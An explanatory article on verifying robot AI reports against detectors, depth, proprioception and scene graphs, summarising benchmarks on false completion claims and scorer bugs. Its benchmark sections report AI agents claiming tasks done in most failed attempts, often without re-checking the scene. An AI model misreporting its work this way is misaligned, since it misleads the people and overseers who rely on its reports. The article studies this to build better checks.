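# Cross-checking robot language reports against independent perception and state estimation

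## What robot reports are and what can check them

A robot language report is a statement that a robot's AI model makes about the scene, the robot itself or the outcome of a task. Robots use these reports to answer people, choose their own next step and announce that a task is over. Some of the reports are false. Cross-checking means testing a report against other evidence, such as the output of an object detector, a depth camera, the robot's joint and force sensors, or a stored record of where things are. Engineers have combined sensors for decades, but checking a sentence against sensor data is a newer problem, and it is difficult because a sentence has no units or error bar.

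A kitchen robot has one arm, a two-finger gripper, a camera on its wrist and another above the counter. A person tells it to put a mug in the sink. After the arm stops moving, the robot reports, "The mug is in the sink and my gripper is empty." This report contains two claims, or statements that can each be true or false independently. The mug could be in the sink while the gripper still holds a spoon, or the gripper could be empty because the mug slipped out over the counter.

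In some systems the report is a line of code. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots by writing programs, has the agent end each task by calling a function named "done" with a written report and a claim of success or failure. The agent must base both on camera images, robot state, contact feedback and the results of its actions, and it cannot see whether the benchmark scored the task as a success.

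### Where the sentence comes from

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, writes the sentence. Typically an image encoder cuts the camera picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. These enter a language model together with the text: the instruction, the conversation so far, often a log of the robot's actions. The model then computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of the whole sentence is a product:

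P(sentence) = P(w₁ | image, text) × P(w₂ | w₁, image, text) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, image, text) × …

The mug's true position does not appear in this product. It affects the sentence only through the image, and only as far as the image shifts the probabilities.

Information from the image does reach the model's words. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified a small group of attention heads, components that fetch information from elsewhere in the input, that extract the concept of an object from the image before the model names it. In 83.6% of the lists the model produced of things in a photograph, these heads attended more at each comma to the object it would name next than to the one it had just named. A different set of heads supplied the language of the answer.

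The VLM usually relies on lower layers to move the arm. Often one of these is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot motions. Beneath it, a controller turns target positions into motor commands. Google's current robot model follows this division. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a reasoning model that talks with people, plans and tracks progress, then hands the motion to a separate VLA. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) puts the controller at roughly 50 to 1,000 cycles a second, while a frontier model at the top may need several seconds to tens of seconds for one decision. Hundreds or thousands of control cycles can pass during that decision, and the VLM receives only some camera frames and whatever status text the lower layers pass up.

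That status text can mislead. A grasp routine may return "success" because it carried out its commands, even though the fingers closed beside the cup. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes this case, with the wrist camera showing the cup still on the shelf. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, point out that a status line inferred from the controller can also report success after an object slips. They showed three VLMs clips of robots moving further from completing a task. One log line claiming progress overturned correct verdicts 10 to 35 percentage points more often than a neutral line did.

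Even when a single model produces both words and motions, the two can still disagree. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a VLA that writes a short plan before it acts. In one example, the plan was to pick up the alphabet soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. On tasks like those in its training data, the written plans were right every time, and most failures came from the motions. So even fluent, correct text is weak evidence of what the arm did. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 105 papers on language in robots, likewise concludes that a readable intermediate text shows neither that its content matches the scene nor that the robot relied on it.

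### Language priors

A language prior is a model's tendency, learned from its training text and images, to favor some statements regardless of what the current image shows. If a robot is told to "put the mug in the sink", moves and then stops, the mug is usually in the sink, so the model is likely to say it is there even before processing the image. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) traces this problem to early visual question answering, where models learned to rely more on the text of the question than on the picture.

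Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, measured the effect in 24 models. They asked each model a multiple-choice question without the picture, then again with it, and kept only the questions the model got wrong without the picture. The "prior adherence rate" is the share of these on which the model gave the same wrong answer after seeing the picture. It was 26% for GPT-5.5, 29% for Gemini 3 Flash and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The pictures show rare scenes chosen to contradict expectation, so these are not error rates for an ordinary kitchen. They do apply to the case that matters here, because a mug that has rolled under the table is also a rare scene. Ma and colleagues conclude that scale does not cure the problem, but their table shows that it helps in the InternVL3.5 family, where the rate falls from 52% at 2 billion parameters to 30% at 38 billion.

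When a vision-language model (VLM) misreports an image, its inner layers often encode the correct answer, so a better camera would not have helped. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained small readout networks on the inner layers of VLMs as the models answered counting questions about altered images. In 62.5% of the cases where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the familiar count instead of the true one, the readout at some middle layer had put more than half its probability on the true count.

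### Four sources of checks

A check tests a claim against evidence other than the report. Robots have several kinds of such evidence. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, that each kind of sensor reveals different facts and fails in different ways.

**Object detectors.** A detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a label and a score. An open-vocabulary detector looks for any object named in words, so the robot can use it to find a "mug" without special training. The output shows that something mug-like appears in the image and where. It doesn't give distance, so a box that overlaps the sink may belong to a mug standing in front of it. A high score also doesn't mean that the detector has found the right mug. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested the detector Grounding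 DINO on simulated scenes in which a target was hidden behind similar objects. The detector still reported the target present in about nine of ten such scenes, because it had found the lookalikes. A second mug on the drying rack could cause the same error in the kitchen.

**Depth sensing.** A depth camera measures the distance to the surface at each pixel. Stereo models match the same patch of texture in the images from two lenses and triangulate, so the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, calibrated a real wrist camera and found noise of 0.17 mm at 12.5 cm and 2.71 mm at 62.5 cm. That is precise enough to tell whether a mug is below the rim of a sink. Missing values are a bigger problem. At some distances, the same camera returned no depth for 22% of pixels. Stereo matching can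 fail on reflective and transparent surfaces, and Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *UA-Depth*, list holes, structured noise and biased distances on glass and shiny metal. A polished steel sink is therefore close to the worst possible background. If the mug is glass, the camera may return the distance of whatever lies behind it, a failure that *When Depth Lies* (2026) describes for transparent objects generally. Depth alone also cannot identify an object, so a bowl of the right size in the right place would pass for the mug.

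**Proprioception and state estimation.** Proprioception is the robot's measurement of its own body, such as joint angles, gripper opening, motor current and force. A state estimate is a continuously updated calculation of where the robot and the objects are, together with its uncertainty. The software usually predicts the next state from the commanded motion, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Proprioception provides the most direct evidence available for the claim "my gripper is empty". If the fingers close until they touch, there is nothing of any real thickness between them, but if they stall at 8 mm against a steady force, there is something between them. This measurement works in the dark and when the camera is blocked. But body sensors cover only what the robot touches. Closed, empty fingers can't show whether a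 mug is in the sink or in pieces on the floor, and an 8 mm gap could mean the gripper is holding a mug handle or a wooden spoon.

A **scene graph** records objects as nodes and the relations between them as edges. If a mug is in a sink, the mug and the sink are nodes, and an "inside" edge joins them. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) describes software that builds such a graph. It labels the objects in the colour image with a detector, places them in three dimensions using the depth image, and uses simple geometric rules to choose among eight relations, such as "inside", "on top of" and "near". The robot is also a node, with a special relation, "inside robot gripper", that the software infers from the gripper state and the detections.

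The graph stores past observations but takes no measurements itself. A robot facing away from the sink can still look up where the mug was, but the entry can go out of date without any sign when a person moves the mug. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore recommends storing when and how the robot obtained each entry. It also distinguishes events from present conditions, because a gripper that closed on a cup a minute ago may not be holding it now. Stored observations are also poor evidence that an object is absent. In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) found that existing systems that search by text or visual similarity almost always return some match, and at best recognised 9% of absent objects as absent.

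### Before acting and before reporting

The robot uses the same sensors for checks at two different times. Before the arm moves, the robot must check whether the mug is at the location given by the VLM, whether the gripper is free to take it, and whether the path to the sink is clear. These checks cover the present scene and a prediction about it, and they must be quick because a person may reach across the counter a second later. Missing an error at this stage can lead to a collision or a broken mug.

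Before reporting, the robot has to determine whether the task is done, which Hansen and Xu count among the hardest problems in robotics. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* splits this into four questions: did the system accept the request, did the execution end, does the intended physical effect hold, and does that effect satisfy what the person wanted? A "success" message from the grasp routine answers at most the first two. A detector and a depth camera can check the physical effect. The person's intent is harder to check, since the robot can put a mug in the sink as asked but set it on top of the wine glasses. The robot usually has more time at this stage, enough to move the wrist camera for another look. A missed error here produces a false completion claim, a report that a task is done when it is not. *RUIBench* (2026), which tested coding agents on robot tasks, found that feedback on single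 actions cannot replace a check of the whole task.

Chen and colleagues examined 64 benchmarks and found that only five explicitly assess whether a system can anticipate the effects of an action and only three whether it can verify the outcome.

### Independence

Two sources are independent to the extent that the things that cause errors in one don't cause errors in the other. If steam covers the wrist camera, a VLM and a detector that both use its image may both be wrong, while the gripper's width measurement is unaffected. A scene graph built only from that detector's output adds no check when the detector is wrong, even though it looks like another source on the system diagram.

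A different kind of model can provide a useful check even when it uses the same image. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) edited an essential part out of 118 photographs and asked ten VLMs whether the part was visible. The models were right at least 93% of the time on the unedited photographs, but on the edited ones the best reached 75% and the worst 44%, mostly because they kept reporting the missing part. Two object detectors did no better overall, but they tended to make a different mistake, overlooking parts that were present. With a lower score threshold, one of them correctly ignored a removed drain hole but then labelled a nearby bubbler hole as the drain. A check can therefore be useful without being more accurate than the model it checks, provided the two make mistakes on different cases. Establishing this requires counting the cases where both fail.

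### Early systems

The idea of giving a language model sensor feedback goes back to *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), which turned the output of success detectors, object lists and scene descriptions into text and added it to a language-model planner's prompt after each step. Over 120 trials in a real office kitchen, many with deliberate disturbances, the success rate rose from 31% without feedback to 60% with success and object feedback. People supplied the object recognition in those trials, and the planner sometimes proposed actions on objects that were not there, despite the feedback. A year later, Liu and colleagues combined colour and depth images, sound and robot state into a text summary, which a language model used to explain failures after the fact. Without sound, the accuracy of explanations for execution failures fell by around 20%, because a microphone picks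 up a dropped object that the camera misses.

In both systems, the language model read the sensor output as additional text, and nothing forced its answer to agree with that output. Later systems made the comparison explicit. Wu and colleagues sample several motion sequences for one written plan and simulate where each would lead. The robot executes only the sequence whose outcome best matches the plan, though a VLM still judges the match.

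## Measure how often unchecked reports are false

Before adding a check to a robot, developers need to measure how often its reports are false without one, so they can tell whether the check helps. They give the robot a set of tasks and let it decide when to end each attempt. A scorer, either a program or a person, separately judges whether the attempt succeeded and doesn't show the robot the verdict. The developers then compare the robot's final report with the verdict.

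If the attempt ended automatically when the mug reached the sink, the robot could infer success from the ending, and its report would only repeat the scorer's verdict. So the attempt has to continue until the robot ends it or runs out of time. The scorer also needs better evidence than the robot has. A simulator can supply the exact position of every object. In a real kitchen, a person can look into the sink and apply a written criterion.

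### Three rates

Suppose the kitchen robot makes 100 attempts to put the mug in the sink. It succeeds in 70 and reports success each time. In the other 30, it reports success 20 times, reports failure six times and runs out of time without a report four times. Three different rates describe these results:

- False claims among completion claims: 20 of 90, or 22%. This is how often a person who hears "done" hears something false.
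- Completion claims among failed attempts: 20 of 30, or 67%. This is how often a failure ends in a false completion claim.
- Failures honestly reported: 6 of 30, or 20%. This rate and the 67% don't add up to 100%, because four failures ended without any report.

The share of completion claims that are false depends heavily on how often the robot fails. If it succeeds in a share s of its attempts, and claims completion in a share t of its successes and a share f of its failures, then

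false share of completion claims = (1 − s) × f / [s × t + (1 − s) × f]

In the example, s = 0.7, t = 1 and f = 0.67, so the false share is 22%. If a better gripper raised s to 0.9 and nothing else changed, the false share would drop to 7%, even though the robot would still claim completion in two-thirds of its failures.

### RUIBench

*RUIBench* (November 2026) measured how often unchecked reports were false for two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Its 30 simulated tasks include solving the Tower of Hanoi, setting up a row of dominoes, finding a hidden egg and inserting a graphics card. The agents receive camera images, noisy depth and the robot's joint and gripper readings. Each reply takes eight simulated seconds, during which the scene keeps changing.

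The benchmark mainly compares 13 ways of commanding the robot, from setting joint angles to calling ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place". Each agent makes 390 attempts, one for each task with each of these interfaces. An attempt ends when the agent declares completion, gives up or runs out of turns or time. The scorer uses logged object positions and passes an attempt only if it reached the goal state, followed the task's rules and showed no sign of faulty physics, such as an object that jumps without contact.

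Claude Code claimed completion in 94.6% of its attempts, and 26.0% of those claims were false. Codex claimed completion in 91.8% of its attempts, and 21.8% of those claims were false. When an attempt failed, Claude Code still claimed completion 82.1% of the time and Codex 70.9%.

Converting these percentages to counts gives 369 completion claims for Claude Code, 96 of them false, and 117 failed attempts. For Codex, it gives 358 claims, 78 of them false, and 110 failed attempts. Both agents therefore claimed completion in every attempt that succeeded, so their only reporting errors were false claims of success. The counts also show that a completion claim carried little information. Assuming that Claude Code had succeeded, without hearing any report, would have been right 70% of the time, compared with 74% after a completion claim. For Codex, the figures are 72% and 78%.

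*RUIBench* doesn't separate attempts in which an agent gave up from those in which it ran out of turns or time. Claude Code therefore honestly reported at most 21 of its 117 failures (18%), and Codex at most 32 of its 110 (29%).

The agents mostly had the evidence they needed to see that their claims were false. After every reply that moves an arm, the software returns new images from all the cameras. The researchers gave the last of these images, with the instruction and the task's hint, to a judge, GPT-6 Astra, that had no memory of the attempt. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Claude Code had made 69.7% of its false claims without making another observation first, and Codex 92.1%. Codex used the same underlying model as the judge, so catching most of its errors required neither a better camera nor a better model.

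In one attempt at the domino task, Codex reported four upright dominoes in a chain and added that "one blue domino fell during handling", but still declared the task complete. The judge saw the fallen domino and concluded that the chain was broken, so Codex had reported the decisive fact correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

The judge's figures cover 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers left out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent completed. On the rest, the judge accepted 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's. The selection raised these rates, because the researchers dropped tasks on which the judge had rejected many true completions. A reviewer model would do worse on an unselected set of tasks.

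**An agent can succeed more often while reporting its failures less accurately.** In a smaller comparison, Claude Code either commanded one action at a time or wrote short programs that combined several actions with observations, with 90 attempts in each condition. Writing programs raised its success rate from 57.8% to 75.6%, but also raised the share of failures it claimed as done from 71.1% (27 of 38) to 86.4% (19 of 22). If the agent claimed all its successes here too, the false share of its completion claims fell from 34% to 22%. That share fell because the agent failed less often, so a developer who looked only at it would wrongly conclude that the reports had improved.

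On a real arm, Claude Code succeeded in 39.4% of attempts across five tasks and Codex in 56.9%. *RUIBench* gives no false-claim rates for these attempts. If the agents claimed completion after successes and after failures at the same rates as in simulation, 56% of Claude Code's completion claims and 35% of Codex's would be false. These figures are projections, but they show why a false-claim rate measured in simulation may be too low for a real kitchen.

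### Checks on single actions

One remedy is to check each grasp and placement as it happens. *RUIBench* tried this with automatic checks that used only robot readings and camera measurements. When compared with 149 labels verified by people, the checks agreed on 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements. It then compared three conditions with 60 attempts each: no check, a check that reported failed actions to the agent, and a check that also retried them automatically.

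| Condition | Successes | Failures | Failures claimed as done |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44 | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Report failed actions | 44 | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Report and retry | 40 | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The counts here are calculated from the published percentages. Reporting failed actions reduced the number of false claims by about one, from 14 of 16 failed attempts to 13 of 16. A 95% confidence interval around 14 of 16 runs from roughly 64% to 97%, so the experiment can't distinguish this small drop from chance. The percentage in the last row fell to 75.0% only because more attempts failed. There were 15 false claims, one more than without any check. Retries rarely helped, as only two of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp.

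Anyone planning a similar trial should therefore base its size on the expected number of failures, not the number of attempts. Estimating a rate near 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 failures, or about 200 attempts in each condition if the robot fails 30% of the time.

Even perfect checks on single actions would miss some failed tasks. Four dominoes can each stand upright where the robot released them and still be too far apart to topple one another. The arm can also knock over the first domino while placing the fourth, after the first has passed its check. Or a robot can pick up the wrong mug and successfully place it in the sink. In each case, the task fails because of how the actions combine or which actions the robot chose, so the final check has to test whether the robot achieved the goal.

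Errors in the checks also accumulate. If a check judges each domino placement correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all four placements correctly only 41% of the time.

### Other agents and other ways of reporting

*CodeActionBench* tested nine combinations of model and control software on 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, running each combination three times on every task. In this benchmark, an overclaim is a false report of success and an underclaim is a false report of failure. The table compares its three most successful combinations with the two agents in *RUIBench*. The shares of false reports for *CodeActionBench* come from its published counts.

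| Benchmark and agent | False among completion claims | Failures claimed as done | Failures honestly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RUIBench*: Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 26.0% | 82.1% | at most 18% |
| *RUIBench*: GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 21.8% | 70.9% | at most 29% |
| *CodeActionBench*: GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 5.3% | 15.0% | 70.0% |
| *CodeActionBench*: Opus 5, shared software | 26.5% | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| *CodeActionBench*: Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.8% | 26.8% | 29.3% |

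The two Claude Code rows have nearly the same false share, 26% and 27%, although Opus 5 reported 27% of its failures as done and the other agent reported 82%. Opus 5 failed more often, in 41 of 75 attempts, and in 18 of those failures it hit a limit before making any claim.

GPT-6 Astra ran under Codex in both benchmarks, yet it reported 71% of its failures as done in one and 15% in the other. The benchmarks use different tasks and different ways of reporting failure. A stuck agent in *CodeActionBench* is meant to call "done" with a claim of failure, whereas *RUIBench* has a separate "give up" command. *CodeActionBench* also rewrote some instructions to spell out what the scorer would require. Either the reporting method or the rewritten instructions could explain the gap, but neither benchmark tested this. The 15% is also imprecise because it comes from only three false claims in 20 failures.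 A developer can't assume that a model's false-claim rate on one benchmark will hold in another system.

Only two of the 675 attempts ended in an underclaim. Of the 491 failures across the nine combinations, 345 ended with no claim, 74 with an overclaim and 72 with a correct report of failure. Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed in only one of its 73 failures, but it made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts. Nearly all of those 70 ended at a budget limit. A robot that reaches such a limit before it can report will make few false reports, so the baseline has to count missing claims separately.

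Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, studied silence and false reports together. Their benchmark, VIGIL, has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, with tasks such as finding an object, switching on a lamp or reporting whether something is open. The agent sees one first-person colour image per step, gets no signal that an action worked, and must finish with a report. VIGIL gives each episode two scores:

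W = 1 if the final state satisfies the task's condition, otherwise 0

B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent ends with a report that matches the state, otherwise 0

The average of W minus the average of B is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the right state but did not report it correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the right state almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. Doubao also reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. InternVL ran out of steps without making a report in 66.1% of all episodes. In 201 of the 399 episodes where it reached the goal, it kept going, mostly moving around the house, until its steps ran out.

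Other models had the opposite problem. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of all episodes with a false report, GPT-5.4 54.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.6%. Because these are percentages of all episodes, they are not comparable with the three rates above. Claude Sonnet 4 made more than three false reports for each episode it both completed and reported correctly. These are older models, so their rates should not be used as estimates for current ones.

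Across ten models, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have misjudged the scene or may have used the report to end the episode, but they can't tell which from their data. Either way, even a crude test of whether anything relevant has changed would catch many of these reports.

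VIGIL also tested whether reporting improves when the agent is told that an object is too far away to reach or that something blocks its path. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, correct completion and reporting rose by 13.0 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4, false reports fell by 23.0 points, but episodes without a report rose by 8.5 points and correct completion and reporting rose by only 0.9. A fall in false reports alone therefore does not show that reports have become more useful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that requiring a report may produce errors that a simple stop command would not.

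### False reports without a camera

Poor vision can't explain all of this. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave four language models control of a simulated household robot and supplied object positions as text, read directly from the simulator. The robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard, then swap the mug and the cube. At the end, the model reported success or failure, and the simulator checked the result.

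The researchers present the results as confusion matrices, which count each combination of declared and actual result. DeepSeek V3.1 declared success in every trial. It never failed the first task, but it failed 24.5% of its 306 attempts at the swap, so it reported 100% of its failures as successes. Over both tasks, only about 12% of its completion claims were false. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also declared success in some failed trials. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in all 34 of its trials, so there is no data on how it reports failures. A perfect score on easy tasks therefore doesn't show that a robot will report failure on harder ones.

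False reports can also persist after an attempt, because the robot in this study saved each final report, including the declared result, in a memory that it searched before later tasks. Adding memories slightly lowered Qwen3 Coder's success at the swap. Shaji and colleagues suspect that failed attempts stored as successes caused this, but they did not test it.

### When the scorer is wrong

All these rates depend on the scorer's verdict being correct. In a simulator, the scorer is usually a short, hand-written program that can have bugs. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the scorers of three widely used simulated benchmarks in November 2026. It distinguishes a phantom success, where the scorer accepts an attempt that does not satisfy the instruction, from a silent failure, where the scorer rejects one that does.

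In their method, a language model reads the task's instruction and the scorer's code and proposes situations in which the two might conflict. The model then builds each situation in the simulator and runs the original scorer on it. A separate VLM judges the rendered images without seeing the code. Across 142 tasks, the model proposed 568 situations, and the scorer gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. After reviewing these and removing duplicates, they were left with 61 defects in 49 tasks. Two people independently confirmed all 61.

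| Benchmark | Phantom successes | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 21 |

In one RoboTwin task, the robot must place an object, here a computer mouse, on a stand. The scorer required the mouse to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the gripper command to be "open". It did not check height or contact. When the robot held the mouse 21 cm above the stand and issued the open command, the scorer recorded a success on the next physics step, before the fingers had moved. The repaired scorer checks whether the fingers still press on the mouse and requires success to last one second.

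A phantom success lowers the baseline by hiding a false report, as when the robot reports that the mouse is on the stand, the scorer agrees, and the mouse is not there. A silent failure raises the baseline because it makes a true report look like an overclaim. In one RoboTwin task, the scorer failed an empty cup standing on its coaster because the gripper command was 0.7 and the scorer required more than 0.8. A robot that correctly reported this task as done would have counted as making a false claim.

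Song and colleagues used the repaired scorers to rescore attempts by existing robot control models. On RoboTwin, between 3.1% and 5.6% of verdicts changed. The largest change was 9.1%, for one model on RoboDojo, but that test covered only tasks with known defects. The models' rankings stayed the same. Small errors matter more for false-claim rates, which often rest on a handful of cases. GPT-6 Astra made three overclaims in 75 attempts on *CodeActionBench*, so wrong verdicts on 4% of attempts could account for all of them.

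*CodeActionBench* builds on RoboTwin's scorers and corrects several of them. The original scorer for putting bread in a skillet could accept bread that the robot was still holding above the pan. The corrected scorer checks the bread's position relative to the skillet and requires both grippers to have released it. Developers who write their own scorer can test it by staging near misses, such as a mug held over the sink or resting on its rim, and unusual but valid successes, such as a mug lying on its side at the bottom.

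## Break the report into claims that a sensor can test

No single instrument can test a whole report, even though a false-claim rate treats each report as true or false. The report must first be split into separate claims, each with its own evidence. Developers can write most of the tests in advance because a kitchen robot makes the same kinds of claim repeatedly. During a task, a language model splits the report into claims, and ordinary software runs the tests that fit them.

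### From sentence to test

Splitting text into claims is routine in fact-checking. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires every claim to follow from the text and to make sense on its own, so "it is in the sink" has to become "the mug is in the sink". Splitting has no natural stopping point. The paper divides a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York into two claims, then shows that the splitting could continue to "California exists". For a robot's report, a workable rule is to stop when a single test can decide each claim.

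Rules for splitting other kinds of text into claims can lose information that matters in a robot's report. The splitting prompt in *CREDENCE* (2026) turns "A because B" into two claims, A and B. Applied to "the mug slipped because the handle was wet", it omits the claim that the wet handle caused the slip, which a robot's list needs as a third claim. The prompt's rule against rewriting an intention as an event does work well for robot reports, where "I will rinse the mug" must not become "I rinsed the mug".

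*IntroConformal* (2026) uses a prompt to split image descriptions into claims. The prompt omits evaluative claims that the image alone can't verify and removes hedges such as "appears to". In a kitchen, that could delete "it is safe to reach across the counter" and leave no record that nobody had tested it. A robot's list should keep both these claims and the hedges.

Each claim then gets a type, such as count or spatial relation, because the type largely determines which instrument can test it. Recording each claim's importance also helps. *SciLens* (2026), which checks scientific claims against tables, separates central claims from background ones and specifies the evidence each central claim needs.

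The test consists of a measurement, a threshold and often a duration, all fixed before anyone looks at the evidence. If a developer finds the mug 4 mm below the rim of the sink and then decides that 4 mm is deep enough, the test could never have failed. The robot benchmark *ManipScope* (2026) counts an object as placed only if it is in the right location, released by the gripper, touching its support, moving at less than 0.08 m/s and turning at less than 1 radian per second.

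Someone still has to choose those numbers. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which concerns software agents, points out that a fixed test moves human judgement into writing the test, where others can review it. It also recommends testing that a thing exists before testing anything else about it. Otherwise "every mug in the sink is upright" passes when the detector finds no mugs.

Song and colleagues confirmed 61 scorer defects, which show how such tests go wrong. In 17 cases the test omitted a condition that the instruction required, and in 15 it added one that the instruction didn't mention. In 16 it relied on an indirect signal, such as the commanded gripper position, instead of the physical state. In 10 it accepted too large a region, and in 3 it gave a result before the scene had settled. One test counted a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup. To find these defects, the model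 wrote down what the instruction required before it described what the code tested, so that the code wouldn't influence how it interpreted the task.

Each claim also needs a time and a pointer to the relevant sensor record. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, stores every confirmed event with its time, the object's identity, the measured target and the attempt it belongs to, so a single contact can't count as two completed steps. Even a good threshold can't replace this record because, as *PIER* (2026) notes, thresholds can't correct stale evidence.

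*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to software agents. The system stores each claim with a type of evidence and its exact location, and rejects the claim if it can't retrieve the source. In a review of 65 disagreements between the system and human graders, all but three were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. That is a good reason to define "in the sink" before the robot starts.

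A claim with no test stays on the list, marked "untested". The instructions in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) state that "Missing evidence creates uncertainty, not falsity." *Trust but Verify*, by Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, gives an example of a judge ignoring this principle. A VLM correctly answered that a picture showed "four labradoodle puppies". The language model judging the answer had only a short caption that mentioned four puppies but no breed, and it gave the answer one point out of five.

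### Which instrument can test which claim

The last column of the table matters as much as the third, because people easily mistake a passed test for proof of more than it measured.

| Claim type | Example | What can test it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "There is a mug on the counter" | Object detector | Whether it is the mug the person meant |
| Absence | "There are no knives on the counter" | Detector, plus depth to show which areas the camera could see | Hidden areas and objects the detector overlooks |
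| Attribute | "The mug is blue", "the mug is full" | Camera for colour, depth for size, wrist force for weight | Properties without a sensor, such as cleanliness |
| Count | "There are three mugs" | Detector, with depth to separate overlapping objects | Mugs behind other mugs |
| Spatial relation | "The mug is in the sink" | Depth and detector; scene graph for objects out of view | Whether the relation still holds later |
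| Distance | "The sink is 40 cm away" | Depth camera | Surfaces that return no depth |
| Contact or holding | "My gripper is empty" | Finger gap, motor current, force | Which object the gripper holds |
| Event | "I rinsed the mug" | Sensor log from before, during and after | Anything between two readings |
| Task completion | "The task is done" | A test for every condition of the task | Wishes that nobody wrote down |
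| Cause | "It slipped because it was wet" | Logs for each part and their order; repeated trials | Whether one caused the other this time |
| Hazard | "It is safe to reach across" | Distance, speed or temperature, against set limits | Dangers that nobody listed |
| Intention | "I will rinse the mug next" | Queued commands now, the action log later | Whether the plan will change |

Some reports need several rows. A report that contains both a count and a list of objects, for example, needs a claim for each, because a model's count can differ from its own list.

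A claim that something is absent applies only to what was searched. In *HEROIC* (2026), where robots search together for a named target, a robot waiting at a suspected location announces "not found" after it has turned to face the spot twice and gone 30 seconds without a fresh detection within 6 m. That supports the claim that the target is not at that location, but not that it is absent from the building. Sanayei and colleagues likewise don't treat an empty search result as proof that something is absent from material the search didn't cover.

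Checking a claim about an event requires a history, because the final position alone can be badly misleading. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes software that supervises a robot's skills and decides which results to accept. In one trial, a four-legged robot had to walk an 18.83 m circuit and return to its starting point. It began about 0.23 m from the goal, and the arrival test accepted anything within 0.40 m, so a test of position alone would have passed before the robot took a step. The supervisor therefore also required evidence of departure, and the recorded track shows that the robot moved as far as 6.20 m from the goal before it came back.

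A claim that a task is complete combines several other claims. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges 84 simulated tasks by position, object state, contact, duration, order of events and path. To place a white mug at the centre of a table, the robot must leave it near the centre, touching the table and free of the gripper. A car that must reverse into a parking space fails if it enters forwards, even if it ends in the correct position. Yang and colleagues add that a success verdict is limited by which physical relations the test represents and how often it samples them.

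### The mug report, claim by claim

"The mug is in the sink and my gripper is empty" makes two claims. A listener will usually assume at least three more: that this is the mug they meant, that it is upright, and that the robot knocked nothing over on the way. None of these follows from the sentence, so a splitter that applies the fact-checking rules will never produce them.

The claims have to come from the task description. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) specifies each task by its starting conditions, its goal and its process constraints. In its jelly-handling task, the robot must lift, return and release the jelly without damaging it at any point. A developer of a kitchen robot can write "knock nothing over" as a process constraint.

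| Claim | Test fixed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mug is in the sink | Depth: whole mug below the rim and inside the basin for one second | Pass |
| The gripper is empty | Fingers close to a gap under 1 mm | Pass |
| The mug is upright | Depth: mug's axis within 15° of vertical | Pass |
| It is the mug the person meant | None | Untested |
| Nothing was knocked over | None | Untested |

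These thresholds are illustrative. Each assumed claim needs its own test result. If the developer made "upright" part of the test for "in the sink", a mug lying on its side would cause a silent failure.

It is also easy to overlook which mug the robot grasped. *ManipScope* acknowledges that some of its task-specific tests can record a success when the robot grasps a wrong object along with the right one.

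### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a report's claims that some check tests:

coverage = claims with a pass or fail result / all claims on the list

(*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* uses "coverage" for something else, the share of the verifiable information in a text that the splitter captures.)

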